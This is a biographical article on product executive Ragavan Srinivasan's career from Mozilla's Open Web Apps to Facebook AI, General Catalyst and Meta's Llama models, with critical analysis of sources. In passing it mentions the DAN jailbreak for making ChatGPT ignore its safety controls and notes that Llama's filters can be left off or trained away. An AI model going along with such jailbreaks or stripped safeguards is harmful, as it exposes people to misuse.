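# Ragavan Srinivasan's product career, from Mozilla to Meta's Llama

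## Who is Ragavan Srinivasan, and what did he do before Facebook?

Ragavan Srinivasan is a product executive who worked at Mozilla, Facebook and the venture capital firm General Catalyst before returning to Facebook's parent company, Meta, in November 2023. In an interview for The TED AI Show's *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI* (2024), he said he was responsible for the roadmap of Llama, Meta's family of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose or computer code. Meta first released Llama in February 2023 and lets others download its weights, the numbers set during training, so they can run and adapt it on their own machines. Meta calls this open source, though Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, as Fortune (2024) pointed out.

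Product managers decide what a team builds, for whom and in what order, and engineers and researchers build it. A head of product owns the roadmap, the plan for which capabilities and versions come when. Srinivasan told The TED AI Show that product managers can either start from a problem people have and invent technology to solve it, or start from a new technical capability and ask what it makes possible.

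### The dates and where they come from

Nearly all the dates in Srinivasan's career come from two career directories. The Org's *Ragavan Srinivasan*, found on a mirror of the site, covers the period from his master's degree to his return to Meta. *Ragavan Srinivasan* on Zonebourse, a French-language stock-market site, covers the degree and his three employers from 2009 to 2023.

| Dates | Organisation | Post or degree | Source of the dates |
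|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Virginia Tech | Master's in computer science | The Org; Zonebourse has the year 2000 only |
| No dates given | Hewlett-Packard | Open-source work, title unknown | None; The Org names the employer |
| No dates given | VMware | Open-source work, title unknown | None; The Org names the employer |
| No dates given | Kids on Computers | Co-founder | None; The Org names the charity |
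| June 2009 – August 2012 | Mozilla | Director of Product | The Org; Zonebourse |
| September 2012 – December 2021 | Facebook | Head of Product, Facebook AI | The Org; Zonebourse |
| January 2022 – September 2023 | General Catalyst | Partner | The Org; Zonebourse |
| From November 2023 | Meta | Vice President, Product | The Org |

The two directories give the same months where they overlap, but both probably drew on his LinkedIn profile, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The Org lists him as "Partner and Head of Product for Facebook AI", apparently merging his General Catalyst and Facebook titles by mistake. Zonebourse lists no current post, presumably because nobody updated the entry after September 2023.

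Other evidence supports the general timeline but not the exact months. Mozilla's archives show him there from 2009 to February 2012. General Catalyst named him among the people featured in its *A Manifesto for Responsible AI*. He told The TED AI Show that he "wasn't here" when Meta made some of its decisions about the first Llama releases, which fits a return to the company in late 2023.

His title at Mozilla is less certain. Both directories list him as Director of Product for all three years, but eWeek called him a product manager in May 2010, and Marketing Dive's *How will Mozilla's open marketplace shake up mobile Web development?* still called him "product manager of apps" in early 2012. He may have been promoted in his last months there, or the directories may have kept the last title he held. "Product manager" is the safer title for the work described below because it was used at the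 time.

### Virginia Tech, Hewlett-Packard, VMware and Kids on Computers

There is very little information about Srinivasan before 2009. Neither directory lists a first degree. The Org has one sentence on his roles at Hewlett-Packard and VMware, which makes software for running several virtual computers on one physical machine. It describes the roles as "primarily in open source initiatives" but gives no titles, dates or projects, and Zonebourse omits both companies. If he held these jobs between his master's degree and Mozilla, as seems likely, that sentence is the only account of almost nine years of his working life. It suggests that he had worked with open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, before he joined an organisation devoted to it.

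The Org also credits him as a co-founder of Kids on Computers, a volunteer charity that sets up computer labs in schools with few resources. The charity has been a registered non-profit in Colorado since 2009, according to Kids on Computers' *About*. Its volunteers equip the labs with donated and new computers loaded with free software and teaching material that work offline. The first lab opened in 2009 near Huajuapan de León in Oaxaca, Mexico, where parents and the school had built an extension that the founders had promised to equip. By 2017 the charity had set up twenty labs in Mexico and other countries, according to Kids on Computers' *Our Labs*.

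It is unclear how much of this Srinivasan did. Kids on Computers' *Board of Directors* names Stormy Peters and Thomas Peters as co-founders and lists the boards for 2013 to 2016, but does not mention him. This doesn't contradict The Org, since a founder can step back early, but the charity's own pages don't support the claim. Hewlett-Packard is a possible link between Srinivasan and Stormy Peters, who founded the office in charge of the company's open-source strategy, but it is a guess that they worked together there.

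### First work at Mozilla: Weave and Firefox Home

The evidence is better for Srinivasan's time at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, because he wrote some of it himself. He started on Weave, an experiment in letting people move their browsing data between machines while keeping control of it. In a 2009 post signed on behalf of the Weave team, he wrote that the team could not deliver its whole vision at once. It would finish synchronisation first and work on identity later, and it planned to release version 1.0 as a Firefox add-on before the end of the year. In mid-December, he wrote to Mozilla's Weave mailing list to reschedule the weekly call, which had the 1.0 release on its agenda.

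Weave's synchronisation feature became Firefox Sync. Mozilla's *Your Firefox in the cloud* says that Sync gave people their bookmarks, history, passwords and open tabs on other computers and phones, and encrypted the data before sending it to a server. Srinivasan then announced Firefox Home, an iPhone app built on Sync, in Mozilla's *Firefox Home Coming Soon to the iPhone* (2010). The app let iPhone owners reach the history, bookmarks and tabs from their most recent Firefox session, but it was not a full browser.

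He wrote that the team would polish the app and submit it to Apple's App Store, and Mozilla released it there in July 2010. It was the first phone product he is known to have announced. His next project aimed to make company-controlled stores like Apple's unnecessary.

### How Open Web Apps was meant to work

That project was Open Web Apps. Mozilla Labs, the organisation's experimental arm, published a design and a working prototype in October 2010. The project was meant to let developers write an app once, using web standards, and have it run in any modern browser on a computer or phone. No source credits Srinivasan with the design, and the team signed its early announcements collectively. His name appears on the project's public posts from December 2011.

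The prototype changed over the following year. By the end of 2011 the process went roughly like this:

1. The developer writes the app in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of ordinary web pages, and puts it on a web server.
2. The developer adds a manifest, a short text file with the app's name, its icons, the page to open at launch and the sites that may offer it for installation. Robin Hawkes, writing Mozilla's guide for game developers, printed the one for Rawkets, a space shooter. An asterisk in the last field allowed any site to offer the game.
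3. A web page with an install button calls a browser command and passes it the manifest's address. The browser then asks the user whether to install the app, and whether to install it like a native program.
4. A piece of software called the web runtime puts an icon on the desktop or phone and opens the app in its own window, without the browser's tabs and address bar. The app runs separately from the user's normal Firefox. At that stage the runtime worked on Windows, Mac and Android.
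5. The browser keeps a record of installed apps, which the user sees as a dashboard of icons. In Mozilla's *Apps/Overview*, a plan for the wider system, a cloud service would also hold this list along with receipts for purchases, so that someone who signed in on a new device would get paid apps back without buying them again.

None of these steps depends on a particular store. Mozilla's *Prototype of an Open Web App Ecosystem* let developers distribute apps directly, "without any gatekeeper", or through several stores that would compete on price, policies and service. The first milestone release included instructions for building a store, according to Mozilla's *First developer release of Web Apps Project* (2011). Mozilla planned its own Marketplace as a reference implementation, a working example that others could download and run on their own sites. The Marketplace handled payments through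 PayPal at first, but Hawkes told developers that they could later sell elsewhere and choose their own payment provider.

Mozilla had not originally wanted to run a store, and Willis (2010) noted in *Mozilla's open web app platform* that the documentation was emphatic about this. He also pointed out that a developer could attach a valid manifest to a site that worked only on an iPhone, and the app would fail when somebody installed it in another browser. Willis thought only persuasion could fix that. One reader replied that Mozilla could run a store and enforce a minimum level of standards compliance.

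A year later Mozilla did announce a store, though its plan was milder than what the reader had suggested. The Marketplace would work out which apps could run on a visitor's device and show those. This would spare users apps that didn't work on their devices, but developers could still write for one platform, which was what Willis had worried about. He was also unimpressed by the demonstration dashboard, which had big, glossy icons but did little that bookmarks couldn't.

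### The December 2011 developer preview

Srinivasan opened the system to outside developers in *Mozilla Labs Apps Developer Preview and documentation are here!* (ragavan, 2011). The page carries only his first name, but Hawkes quoted the text a few days later and attributed it to him by his full name. Developers who signed up could test how the coming Marketplace would handle app submissions and sales. Mozilla capped the preview at 3,000 developers, first come, first served. Firefox users had to install a runtime add-on before signing up, and Android users a runtime application.

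He objected that existing app stores tied apps to closed ecosystems, and that people could not use the same app across all their devices. He also said that other apps and web services could not reach the data inside an app, and that users had too little choice. He wanted developers to build with open web technology and to distribute and sell their work as freely as they could publish a website. He was stating aims, and he gave no figures and did not discuss why people liked the closed stores.

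Readers pressed on some of the weak points in the comments. Robert Nyman answered for Mozilla; there are no replies from Srinivasan.

The most awkward question came from a reader called pd, who asked why a project meant to keep the web open required people to download a runtime, when Firefox should surely support apps by itself. Pd also asked how this differed from XULRunner, an earlier Mozilla runtime that pd said had been abandoned. Nyman did not answer this directly. Mozilla's plans offer a partial defence, since the runtime was meant to give web apps what a browser tab could not, including their own icons and windows and access to the device's functions. But a developer who had to tell customers to install extra software first was still some way from the promise of apps that run anywhere.

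Russell Krupke objected to the manifest because Opera already used a widget format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, and Google's Chrome had its own format. He asked why Mozilla should add a third. The objection was strong, because Mozilla had argued for the project on the basis of shared standards but had begun by writing its own. Nyman first said he would find out. In February 2012 he replied that every existing format had parts that did not fit what Mozilla wanted to do, though he did not say which parts, and that discussions about a common solution were under way.

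Another reader, JM, defended the closed stores because they check software for malware, which JM thought might be the main reason people use them. Nyman said Mozilla's store would take the same precautions as Mozilla did with browser add-ons, but accepted that without a gatekeeper, users would have to decide whether they trusted a company selling apps from its own site.

### The Mozilla Marketplace

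On 22 February 2012, in a post listed under his name on Mozilla's author page, Srinivasan announced that the Marketplace would take its first submissions the following week, during Mobile World Congress, the phone industry's trade fair in Barcelona. Mozilla (2012) billed the Marketplace as the first market for apps built with web technology that was independent of any device or operating system. Developers who submitted early would reserve their app's name and have a chance of being featured when the store opened to consumers later that year.

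Mozilla's press release also described new APIs, the commands through which an app can use functions of a browser or device, which Mozilla would submit to the W3C. It also described an identity system that would tie a purchased app to its buyer rather than to a particular phone.

Brendan Eich, the creator of JavaScript and one of Mozilla's leaders, said Srinivasan's announcement inspired him to write *Mobile Web API Evolution*, a post about Mozilla's work on web standards. It listed more than a dozen APIs to which Mozilla had contributed, including some that let web pages read the battery level, make the phone vibrate, send text messages or place calls. Web apps could compete with native ones only if they could do the same things. Eich described Open Web Apps and Boot to Gecko, Mozilla's project to build a web-based phone operating system, as "the fuel for this fire".

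Eich's remark is the best outside evidence that people at the top of Mozilla noticed Srinivasan's work, but Srinivasan was not among the engineers Eich named for editing the standards or building the prototypes. He worked on the product for which the engineers were building these functions.

He also spoke to the press, telling Marketing Dive that HTML5, the current version of the web's markup language, put users and developers on an even playing field "without the baggage that comes with proprietary technology". He said Mozilla was building products to free both groups from "ecosystem lock-ins". He also called the web the world's largest marketplace, and Todd Simpson, Mozilla's chief of innovation, said something similar in the press release. The quotations are better evidence that he was a spokesman for the project than that he held distinctive views.

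Submissions opened as planned, and Mozilla (2012) declared that the apps project had "graduated from experiment to platform". By then many people were working on it. Joe Stagner, a senior programme manager, wrote the post inviting developers in. He told them that Mozilla was still working on payments, backup and synchronisation, as Taft (2012) reported in *MWC 2012*. Some of the features meant to set the Marketplace apart were therefore unfinished.

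### What became of the Marketplace and Firefox OS

Srinivasan left Mozilla in August 2012, according to the directories. In October, Mozilla decided to start with phones, having previously believed that desktop computers were the right place to start, according to its *Update on Firefox Marketplace* (2012). The first targets were Firefox for Android and Firefox OS, the new name for Boot to Gecko. Mozilla (2012) had described Boot to Gecko as a complete operating system for the open web that needed no apps written for a particular platform.

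Mozilla said other platforms would follow and that it remained committed to the desktop, but the change narrowed the plan considerably. Srinivasan had written of apps for any modern device, operating system or browser, while the store would now begin with Mozilla's own browser on Android and its own phones. This had a practical advantage, since Mozilla could put the runtime into software it controlled instead of asking people to install it separately.

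In February 2013 Mozilla announced that Firefox OS would launch with the store, by then called Firefox Marketplace. In *Firefox OS Enables App Discovery without Download* (2013), Mozilla promised apps including Cut the Rope, SoundCloud, Twitter and Facebook. Mozilla announced in December 2015 that it would stop selling Firefox OS phones through mobile carriers, and it closed the Marketplace in 2018. The first reader to comment on Srinivasan's developer preview, LorenzoC, had complained that Mozilla took up projects and then abandoned them. Nyman had replied that he definitely hoped this one would be worth it.

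## What did he do at Facebook AI and General Catalyst?

Srinivasan joined Facebook in September 2012, the month after he left Mozilla, and stayed for a little over nine years. By the end he was head of product for Facebook AI, the company's central AI organisation. The Org credits him with leading product management for the "central innovation team", but neither it nor Zonebourse names a product he worked on.

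It is also unclear when he took the AI post. Both directories have a single entry for all nine years, as if he had been head of product from his first day. He can't have held the AI post that long, because Facebook only set up its AI research laboratory in December 2013. He almost certainly had another job there first, and he could have been promoted at any time in the following eight years.

Zonebourse lists separately the two titles that The Org combined, and it names him as a partner only at General Catalyst. Zonebourse's version is much more plausible, since "partner" is the usual title for a senior investor at a venture capital firm.

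A third directory supports this reading. NFX's *Investing Profile* of a "Ragavan S" describes him as head of product at Facebook AI and an angel investor, someone who invests their own money in start-ups. He is probably Srinivasan, because the job matches and his listed connections include John Lilly, Mozilla's chief executive when Srinivasan started there. The profile gives a range of $1,000 to $50,000 per investment, with a preferred amount of $10,000. If the profile is his, he was making small investments in start-ups before investing became his job.

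### Product management in a central AI group

A central AI group mainly serves other teams in its own company, whereas most product managers look after something the public uses, such as a messaging app. If the group's researchers build a model that recognises objects in pictures, users benefit only once the photos team adds it to its product. The head of product therefore has to work out which problems several teams share, decide which of them the researchers should take on, and persuade the teams to adopt the result.

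Srinivasan described part of this process to The TED AI Show in 2024. The central team trains a general-purpose model, and product teams then fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own tasks. Users indicate whether an answer was helpful, and the product team uses that feedback to improve its version. Little of it goes back into the general model.

He said Meta had refined its AI systems with user feedback well before today's chatbots, and gave Facebook's translations as an example. A translation can be accurate but miss new slang or how people really talk, and users' reactions help the team correct it. He was speaking for the company and didn't say whether he had worked on translations himself.

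Getting research into products also depended on shared software. Facebook had been maintaining two frameworks (toolkits for building and running AI models), Caffe2 and PyTorch. Meta's *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook* explains that the company standardised on PyTorch so that engineers could experiment with a model and launch it at full scale on the same platform. Each product team had to convert its own systems, and teams did this in different ways because their models ranged from ranking to translation and varied greatly in size and complexity.

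Several other people had a hand in this work:

- Joseph Spisak was the product manager for Facebook's open-source AI platform, which included PyTorch, according to Spisak and Lu, in *Scaling AI experiences at Facebook with PyTorch*.
- Srinivas Narayanan led the applied research team, which worked on images, language, speech and personalisation for Facebook's products. He spoke about deploying AI across the company in *AI at Facebook Scale with Srinivas Narayanan* (2021).
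- At the company's 2019 developer conference, leaders from research, engineering and product presented tools that needed fewer hand-labelled examples and systems that detected harmful content automatically, as Facebook (2019) reported.

A head of product for Facebook AI would have dealt with this kind of work, but it would be wrong to credit Srinivasan with any of these projects. Meta reorganised its central AI group in 2022, after he had left.

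### Responsible innovation at General Catalyst

In January 2022, Srinivasan became a partner at General Catalyst, which buys stakes in young companies. The Org says he focused on "Responsible Innovation" and worked with founders who were using AI and machine learning to change their industries.

General Catalyst had already adopted the idea of responsible innovation when Srinivasan joined. Hemant Taneja, who led the firm, had set it out the month before in *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* (2021). Taneja wanted investors to build companies "for both growth and good" from the start, and he rejected Milton Friedman's view that a corporation exists only to maximise value for its shareholders. He also announced that the firm was a founding partner of Responsible Innovation Labs, a new organisation that would set standards for technology companies.

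Taneja gave two reasons why investors should take this on. One was that regulators couldn't do it for them, because regulators lacked the expertise and had little to inspect at an AI company beyond a room of servers. The other was that the best investments grow over many years, and society only lets a company grow for that long if it serves society's long-term interests, so investors don't have to choose between doing good and making money.

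The financial argument is too convenient. Tobacco companies rewarded their shareholders for most of the twentieth century while their products killed customers. A venture firm can also sell its stake long before the public discovers the harm a company has done. Taneja may be right that some harmful companies eventually lose money because of the harm they do, but in plenty of other cases an investor would have to give up money to act responsibly.

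Srinivasan's own investments are harder to trace. General Catalyst's index of its AI commentary from early 2023 has nine entries, and he features in only one, the manifesto described below. The entry on Adept, an AI company that had raised $350 million, features his colleague Deep Nishar. It isn't clear whether Srinivasan led investments, as partners at venture firms often do, or mainly advised companies the firm had already backed, as some do.

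### *A Manifesto for Responsible AI*

General Catalyst published *A Manifesto for Responsible AI* on 10 April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The firm featured Srinivasan alongside Chris Kauffman, Carin Watson and Alex Momeni, and the text is written in the firm's voice throughout. It is evidence of what he was working on, but no passage can be treated as his own opinion.

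The firm argued that earlier waves of AI had always been short of data, computing power, talent or good algorithms, and that all four were now available together. The public had also gone from watching AI to using it. General Catalyst called itself an optimistic participant in this new era and listed three principles to guide its investing:

1. Everyone involved shares the job of building trust in AI.
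2. Lasting success will go to those who adopt responsible AI before they are forced to.
3. Policies will only work as well as the tools that support them.

#### Who is responsible for a deepfake?

To explain the first principle, the firm divided responsibility among five groups. It then asked who would be to blame if a deepfake (a fabricated video or voice recording of a real person) spread false information.

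| Group | What General Catalyst asked of it | Its part in the deepfake | The question for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologists | Set limits on access and use | Created the underlying models | Should they have abandoned the research? |
| Practitioners, who build products with AI | Strengthen those limits and add others to suit their users | Created the deepfake software | Should they have left it unbuilt? |
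| Consumers | Moderate their own use and each other's | Believed the deepfake and reposted it | Should they have checked it first? |
| Policymakers and community leaders | Protect safety and civil liberties without holding back innovation | Allowed it to spread through their policies, or lack of them | Should they have restricted creative work or internet access? |
| Investors | Use their money and voting power to promote responsible AI | Funded the models and software | Should they have withheld the money? |

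General Catalyst didn't answer any of these questions. It argued that the groups depend on one another and that a mistake by one can damage trust in all of them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much responsibility each group has, and if five groups share it, each can blame the other four. Most of the questions also offer an extreme choice, such as giving up the research, when the harder decisions are which safeguards to add and who pays for them.

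The example also leaves out the social network that carried the deepfake and the person who made it to deceive people, who is surely the most to blame.

The division between technologists and practitioners is more useful, because the people who build a model can't foresee every use of it, and the company that builds a product on it knows its customers better. Srinivasan later described Llama's safety measures in similar terms.

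#### Questions for founders

For the second principle, General Catalyst compared responsible AI to a dam, which is easier to build before the reservoir fills. It told founders that the era of "move fast and break things", Facebook's motto during Srinivasan's first year and a half there, was over.

The firm said it never wrote an investment memo without considering its responsible innovation values. Before investing, it asked questions along these lines:

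- What does the company want to change in the world?
- Do its business model and strategy fit the firm's values of inclusive prosperity, environmental sustainability or good citizenship?
- Who could the company's decisions help or harm, directly or indirectly?
- Is the team diverse enough to understand all those people?
- What might go wrong as the company grows, and how would its leaders and General Catalyst reduce the risks?

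The first three closely follow questions in Taneja's 2021 post, so Srinivasan and his colleagues were mostly applying an existing approach to AI. The last question is the most demanding, because it also covers what General Catalyst itself would do. But none of the five is specific to AI, and a founder could answer them all without explaining where the training data came from or how the company had tested its model. General Catalyst also didn't say which answers would make it refuse to invest, or give an example of a company it had turned down.

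There is little evidence for the claim that companies benefit from acting early. The firm mentioned a "jailbreak" called DAN, a way of getting ChatGPT to ignore its safety controls. It also mentioned deepfakes of Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin that the non-profit RepresentUS commissioned before the 2020 US election. Television networks refused to show them, but they spread widely online. Both cases show that people can use AI in troubling ways, but not that careful companies do better than careless ones. The deepfakes are also an odd example of unintended consequences, since RepresentUS presumably wanted people to watch them.

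#### Five classes of tools

The third principle is based on the fact that a small start-up couldn't necessarily do as much as Google or Facebook to comply with the many responsible AI frameworks governments and industry groups had written. General Catalyst wanted cheap, widely available tools to help start-ups comply, and sorted them into five classes.

| Class | Purpose | Examples the firm gave |
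|---|---|---|
| Fairness and inclusion | Find and reduce bias against individuals or groups | IBM's AI Fairness 360, Google's What-If Tool |
| Transparency and agency | Explain a system's decisions and let people correct them | Hugging Face's model cards, Stanford's HELM |
| Security and privacy | Protect data and find weaknesses that attackers could use | Gretel, OpenMined, CleverHans |
| Robustness and reliability | Keep a system working as intended | Monte Carlo, Robust Intelligence |
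| Alignment and safety | Give AI values similar to people's and make its output traceable | Anthropic's constitutional approach, Hive, GPTZero |

The argument is strongest for the first four classes. A start-up with five engineers can run a free bias test but probably can't build one. Srinivasan came from one of the two large companies the firm used for comparison, so he would have known how much greater their resources were.

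The fifth class is weaker. Anthropic's constitutional approach trains a model to follow a written set of principles, so it bears on the model's values. Hive's software identifies problematic content, and GPTZero tries to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Both are useful, but they deal with what a model has already produced and don't change its aims. General Catalyst did concede that alignment was among the field's most elusive problems.

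The firm also had a financial interest in the argument. It invited people building such tools to get in touch, and predicted that tools for tracing AI-generated content could open up large opportunities. Its closing list of companies that shared its outlook included Hive, along with Adept and Grammarly. This interest doesn't make the case for tools wrong, but a venture firm has an obvious reason to prefer solutions that start-ups can sell.

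### The Responsible AI Coalition

A few months later, Responsible Innovation Labs was turning similar ideas into procedures. The organisation's mid-2023 *Overview* of its Responsible AI Coalition describes a planned protocol for start-ups and their investors, who it thought were poorly served by existing efforts. The protocol would have five parts: a commitment to responsible AI, appropriate transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, audits with evidence of trustworthiness, and continual improvement. The audits would go further than the manifesto's questions because companies would have to provide evidence.

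The coalition's core working group had twenty members and met weekly over the summer. Three came from General Catalyst: Taneja, Drake Pooley and Kauffman, who had worked on the manifesto. Meta's chief ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, was also a member. Srinivasan was not listed, but he may still have contributed, because a wider coalition of investors, executives, founders and academics was also involved in the work. The group planned to publicise the protocol in September 2023, the month the directories give for Srinivasan's departure from General Catalyst.

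## What did he do as head of product for Llama?

Srinivasan returned to Meta in November 2023 as Vice President of Product, according to The Org, which doesn't mention Llama. The TED AI Show gave him the same title when it published its interview with him on 15 October 2024, and the host credited his team with developing and releasing the Llama models. He was also responsible for the roadmap, so "head of product for Llama" is a fair description of his job, though neither source gives it as his title. It's unclear whether he had the Llama job from the start or took it on during the following eleven months.

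The interview is the only detailed account of his work on Llama. The published transcript is machine-generated and misspells both his name and "Llama", so its general sense is more reliable than its exact wording.

### The models he inherited

By the time Srinivasan came back, Meta had released two generations of Llama and decided to give the models away. It offered the first only to researchers who applied for access, but the model leaked online within weeks. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Zuckerberg and other leaders then argued over what to do with the second. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for something people were used to getting free, and what would happen if somebody used it for hacking. Zuckerberg settled the argument himself, and Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023.

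When the TED host asked about the leak, Srinivasan relied on what colleagues had told him and described unexpected enthusiasm from developers, followed by a clear opportunity for Meta. He didn't mention the leak itself, Meta's attempts to get the copies taken down, or a critical letter from two US senators. Goldman's account is fuller and quotes people who took part.

### Three goals for the roadmap

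Srinivasan said the Llama team had three goals:

1. Make progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said the industry had no agreed definition of AGI, and described Meta's version as systems with superhuman abilities that help people stay connected and give them more value.
2. Give Meta's own products the best possible models. The main one was Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.
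3. Meet the needs of the outside developers who build on Llama.

He used multimodal models, which handle images, video and sound as well as text, to explain how these fit together. AGI would need all of them, because people use all of them, so the team can't decide where to begin from the first goal alone. It therefore asks Meta's product groups what they need. If they need image understanding more than video understanding, the team adds images first in the next version, and the release counts as progress on both research and products. The example was hypothetical, but it fits what Meta had just done, since Meta AI had gained the ability to interpret images that September.

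The host wondered whether regular product launches got in the way of long-term research. Srinivasan said they didn't, because each launch proved that the research was useful to people. He didn't explain what the team does when Meta's products and outside developers need different things, which is probably the harder part of the job.

The context window in Llama 3.1, released in 2024, suggests an answer. Joe Spisak, another of Llama's product leaders, said that both groups had asked for a longer window, which lets a model consider more text at once. Llama 3.1 gave outside developers one, but Spisak admitted in Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* that Meta had a much longer one internally.

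### Seven sizes of Llama

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, another name for its weights. Larger models are usually more capable but need more expensive hardware. Srinivasan said that most large models came from companies with cloud businesses, which let customers reach the models only over the internet. Most of Meta's users were on phones, often with a poor connection or with data they didn't want to send anywhere. Meta released Llama in seven sizes in 2024:

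| Parameters | Released | Whom he said it served |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion and 70 billion | April | Most developers, for everyday use in finished apps |
| 405 billion | July | Developers who need the most capable model and can run it in the cloud |
| 11 billion and 90 billion | September | Most developers, for everyday use in finished apps |
| 1 billion and 3 billion | September | Developers of apps that run offline or privately on a phone or laptop |

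A few weeks after the smallest models came out, he already had examples of what people did with them. Some developers ran the 3-billion-parameter version entirely inside a web browser. Another connected Llama to the text messages on a laptop and asked it questions about them, which would work even on a plane.

Developers could also distil the largest model, which means training a smaller model on its output so that the smaller one picks up some of its ability at a much lower running cost. Srinivasan's example was a company researching new drugs. A general model contains a little information about protein sequences, but the company could train it further on its own data and then distil the result into a small, specialised model. Meta had to change Llama's licence to let developers train other models on its output, which took many meetings with Zuckerberg, according to Spisak. No source describes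 Srinivasan's part in the change.

He also suggested using models of several sizes together, with a small one answering questions about the weather and a large one handling hard questions. Two years later, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made much the same case to Kantrowitz (2026) in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, arguing that companies should save an expensive model for the tasks that need it and use cheaper ones elsewhere.

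### Why give Llama away?

Srinivasan first had to explain why Meta built its own models when Apple was relying on other companies for some of its AI. He said that whoever builds a model chooses its languages and abilities and how soon it gets them, and that Meta had too many products to leave those choices to others.

He argued for openness by saying that new technologies tend to start with one or two closed systems, and then an open alternative appears and becomes the standard. His example was web browsers. He knew that case well from Mozilla, but the open alternative to closed app stores that he also worked on there failed. App stores may be the closer comparison, because models, like phones, are too expensive for all but a few companies to make.

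The host asked how Meta measured its return on an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Srinivasan gave no figures, but said outside developers made Llama run more efficiently on different hardware and built tools, such as database connections, that Meta could then use. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that Meta's reasons were "the big puzzle" and hard to justify on economic grounds alone.

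Spisak had a better answer, which was that Meta lost little revenue by giving its models away because it didn't sell access to them, and that it expected to make its money from the products it built with them. That was the case in 2024, but Meta's incentives would change if it ever started selling access.

Srinivasan overstated how unusual Meta was. He said it was the only organisation that both released models openly and did its own pre-training, the most expensive stage of training. Mistral, a French company whose team included former Meta researchers, was also doing this, and the host pointed out that Google had released smaller open models called Gemma. Srinivasan replied that a company either commits fully to open source or makes a token effort, and that developers can tell the difference. Later in the interview he made the more defensible claim that nobody else was training and releasing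 open models at Meta's scale.

### The Creative Commons comparison

The host also asked him about a common criticism, that Llama has open weights but isn't really open source. Srinivasan said people had defined open source with software in mind, whereas a model combines software, data and weights. He compared models to writing, music and pictures. Open-source licences had never quite suited those either, so people created Creative Commons licences, which let authors share their work on stated terms. He expected the AI community to agree on something similar, with Meta closely involved.

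The comparison is partly fair, because some Creative Commons licences restrict what people can do with a work, and so did Llama's. But Creative Commons gave its licences a new name, while Meta kept calling Llama open source even though another term was available. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, complained that Meta was "confusing" users and noted that Google and Microsoft had switched to "open weights", as Goldman reported.

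The dispute was also about the limits Meta had placed on Llama 2. Meta restricted its use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to keep out its largest competitors, and didn't release the training data. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, dismissed the critics, comparing them to people who insist that only vinyl is good music. Srinivasan took the question more seriously, but he didn't defend either restriction.

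### Safety

Srinivasan gave three principles when asked how Meta prevents misuse. Developers should have the choice and control to do the right thing. Safety depends on the whole system, not only the model. Safety work has to run from the first plans for a model until it reaches consumers, so the team was already considering safety as it planned Llama 4.

He thought the second principle was the most important. Meta builds some protection into the model, but if it tried to put all of it there, the model would become too rigid to be useful. So it also releases Llama Guard, a set of filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The developers of a tutoring app and a dating app can use the same model and set different limits. This is close to General Catalyst's view that the companies building products should add safeguards to suit their own users.

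It's a sensible arrangement for developers who want to behave well, but someone who downloads Llama to write scams or malware can leave the filters off. They can also train the model further to weaken its built-in protections, using the same access to the weights that Srinivasan recommended to drug researchers. He gave no answer to this in the interview, although the question was about misuse.

His colleagues didn't offer much of one either. In November 2024, Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. A month later, when someone asked Manohar Paluri, Meta's vice president of generative AI engineering, about safety, he talked about the benefits of openness (Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*). Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds AI safety work, accepted open models in general but told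 Goldman that Meta shouldn't keep releasing "ever more powerful versions".

The host also asked Srinivasan whether open models are harder for governments to oversee. He said they had the opposite effect, because governments that wanted their own national model came to Meta for advice. That may well be true, but he was describing governments as users of AI, when the host had asked about regulation.

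### Who else ran Llama?

Several people had jobs that overlapped with his:

- **Ahmad Al-Dahle** was head of generative AI. Zuckerberg chose him in 2023 to lead a new team that would develop models and put them into Meta's products quickly.
- **Manohar Paluri** was the vice president on the engineering side.
- **Joe Spisak** was a director of product management and led work on Llama and its outside ecosystem. Sequoia Capital also called him head of product management for generative AI, a title that sounds very much like Srinivasan's job.
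- **Rangaprabhu Parthasarathy** was a director of product who worked on developing and launching particular models. Postman's *Rangaprabhu Parthasarathy* credits him with shipping Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick after work on Llama 3.2, the September 2024 release.

A vice president normally outranks a director, so Spisak and Parthasarathy may have reported to Srinivasan, but no source describes the reporting lines. The three shared responsibility for the models. Most likely, Srinivasan set priorities across the whole Llama family while the two directors handled particular releases and outside partners.

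### Llama 4 and the reorganisations of 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Fortune (2026) wrote that critics had widely panned it as a dud. Meta had promoted it with test results from models that differed from the ones it gave the public, according to Understanding AI, and it did not release Behemoth, the largest version, in the year after announcing it.

Bosworth later told Kantrowitz that an AI company normally has some people improving its current model and others exploring new approaches for later ones. He thought Meta had used up all its new ideas on Llama 3 without realising it, so it had none left for Llama 4. It fell behind on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model at a time.

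This was a failure of planning, but it would be unfair to blame Srinivasan for it, even though he was responsible for Llama's roadmap until at least October 2024. Bosworth named nobody and said the whole company hadn't been focused enough on AI. Six months before the release, Srinivasan had also told the TED host that future models should be able to reason and plan as people do, and to carry out tasks such as buying concert tickets. He was aiming for the right capabilities, but Meta's research wasn't far enough along to achieve them.

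Meta reorganised the work twice within a few months. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, split it between two groups in May 2025. Connor Hayes ran the AI products team, which handled Meta AI. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations, which was responsible for the Llama models. Cox wanted the groups to depend less on each other, whereas Srinivasan had described a roadmap that weighed research and product needs together.

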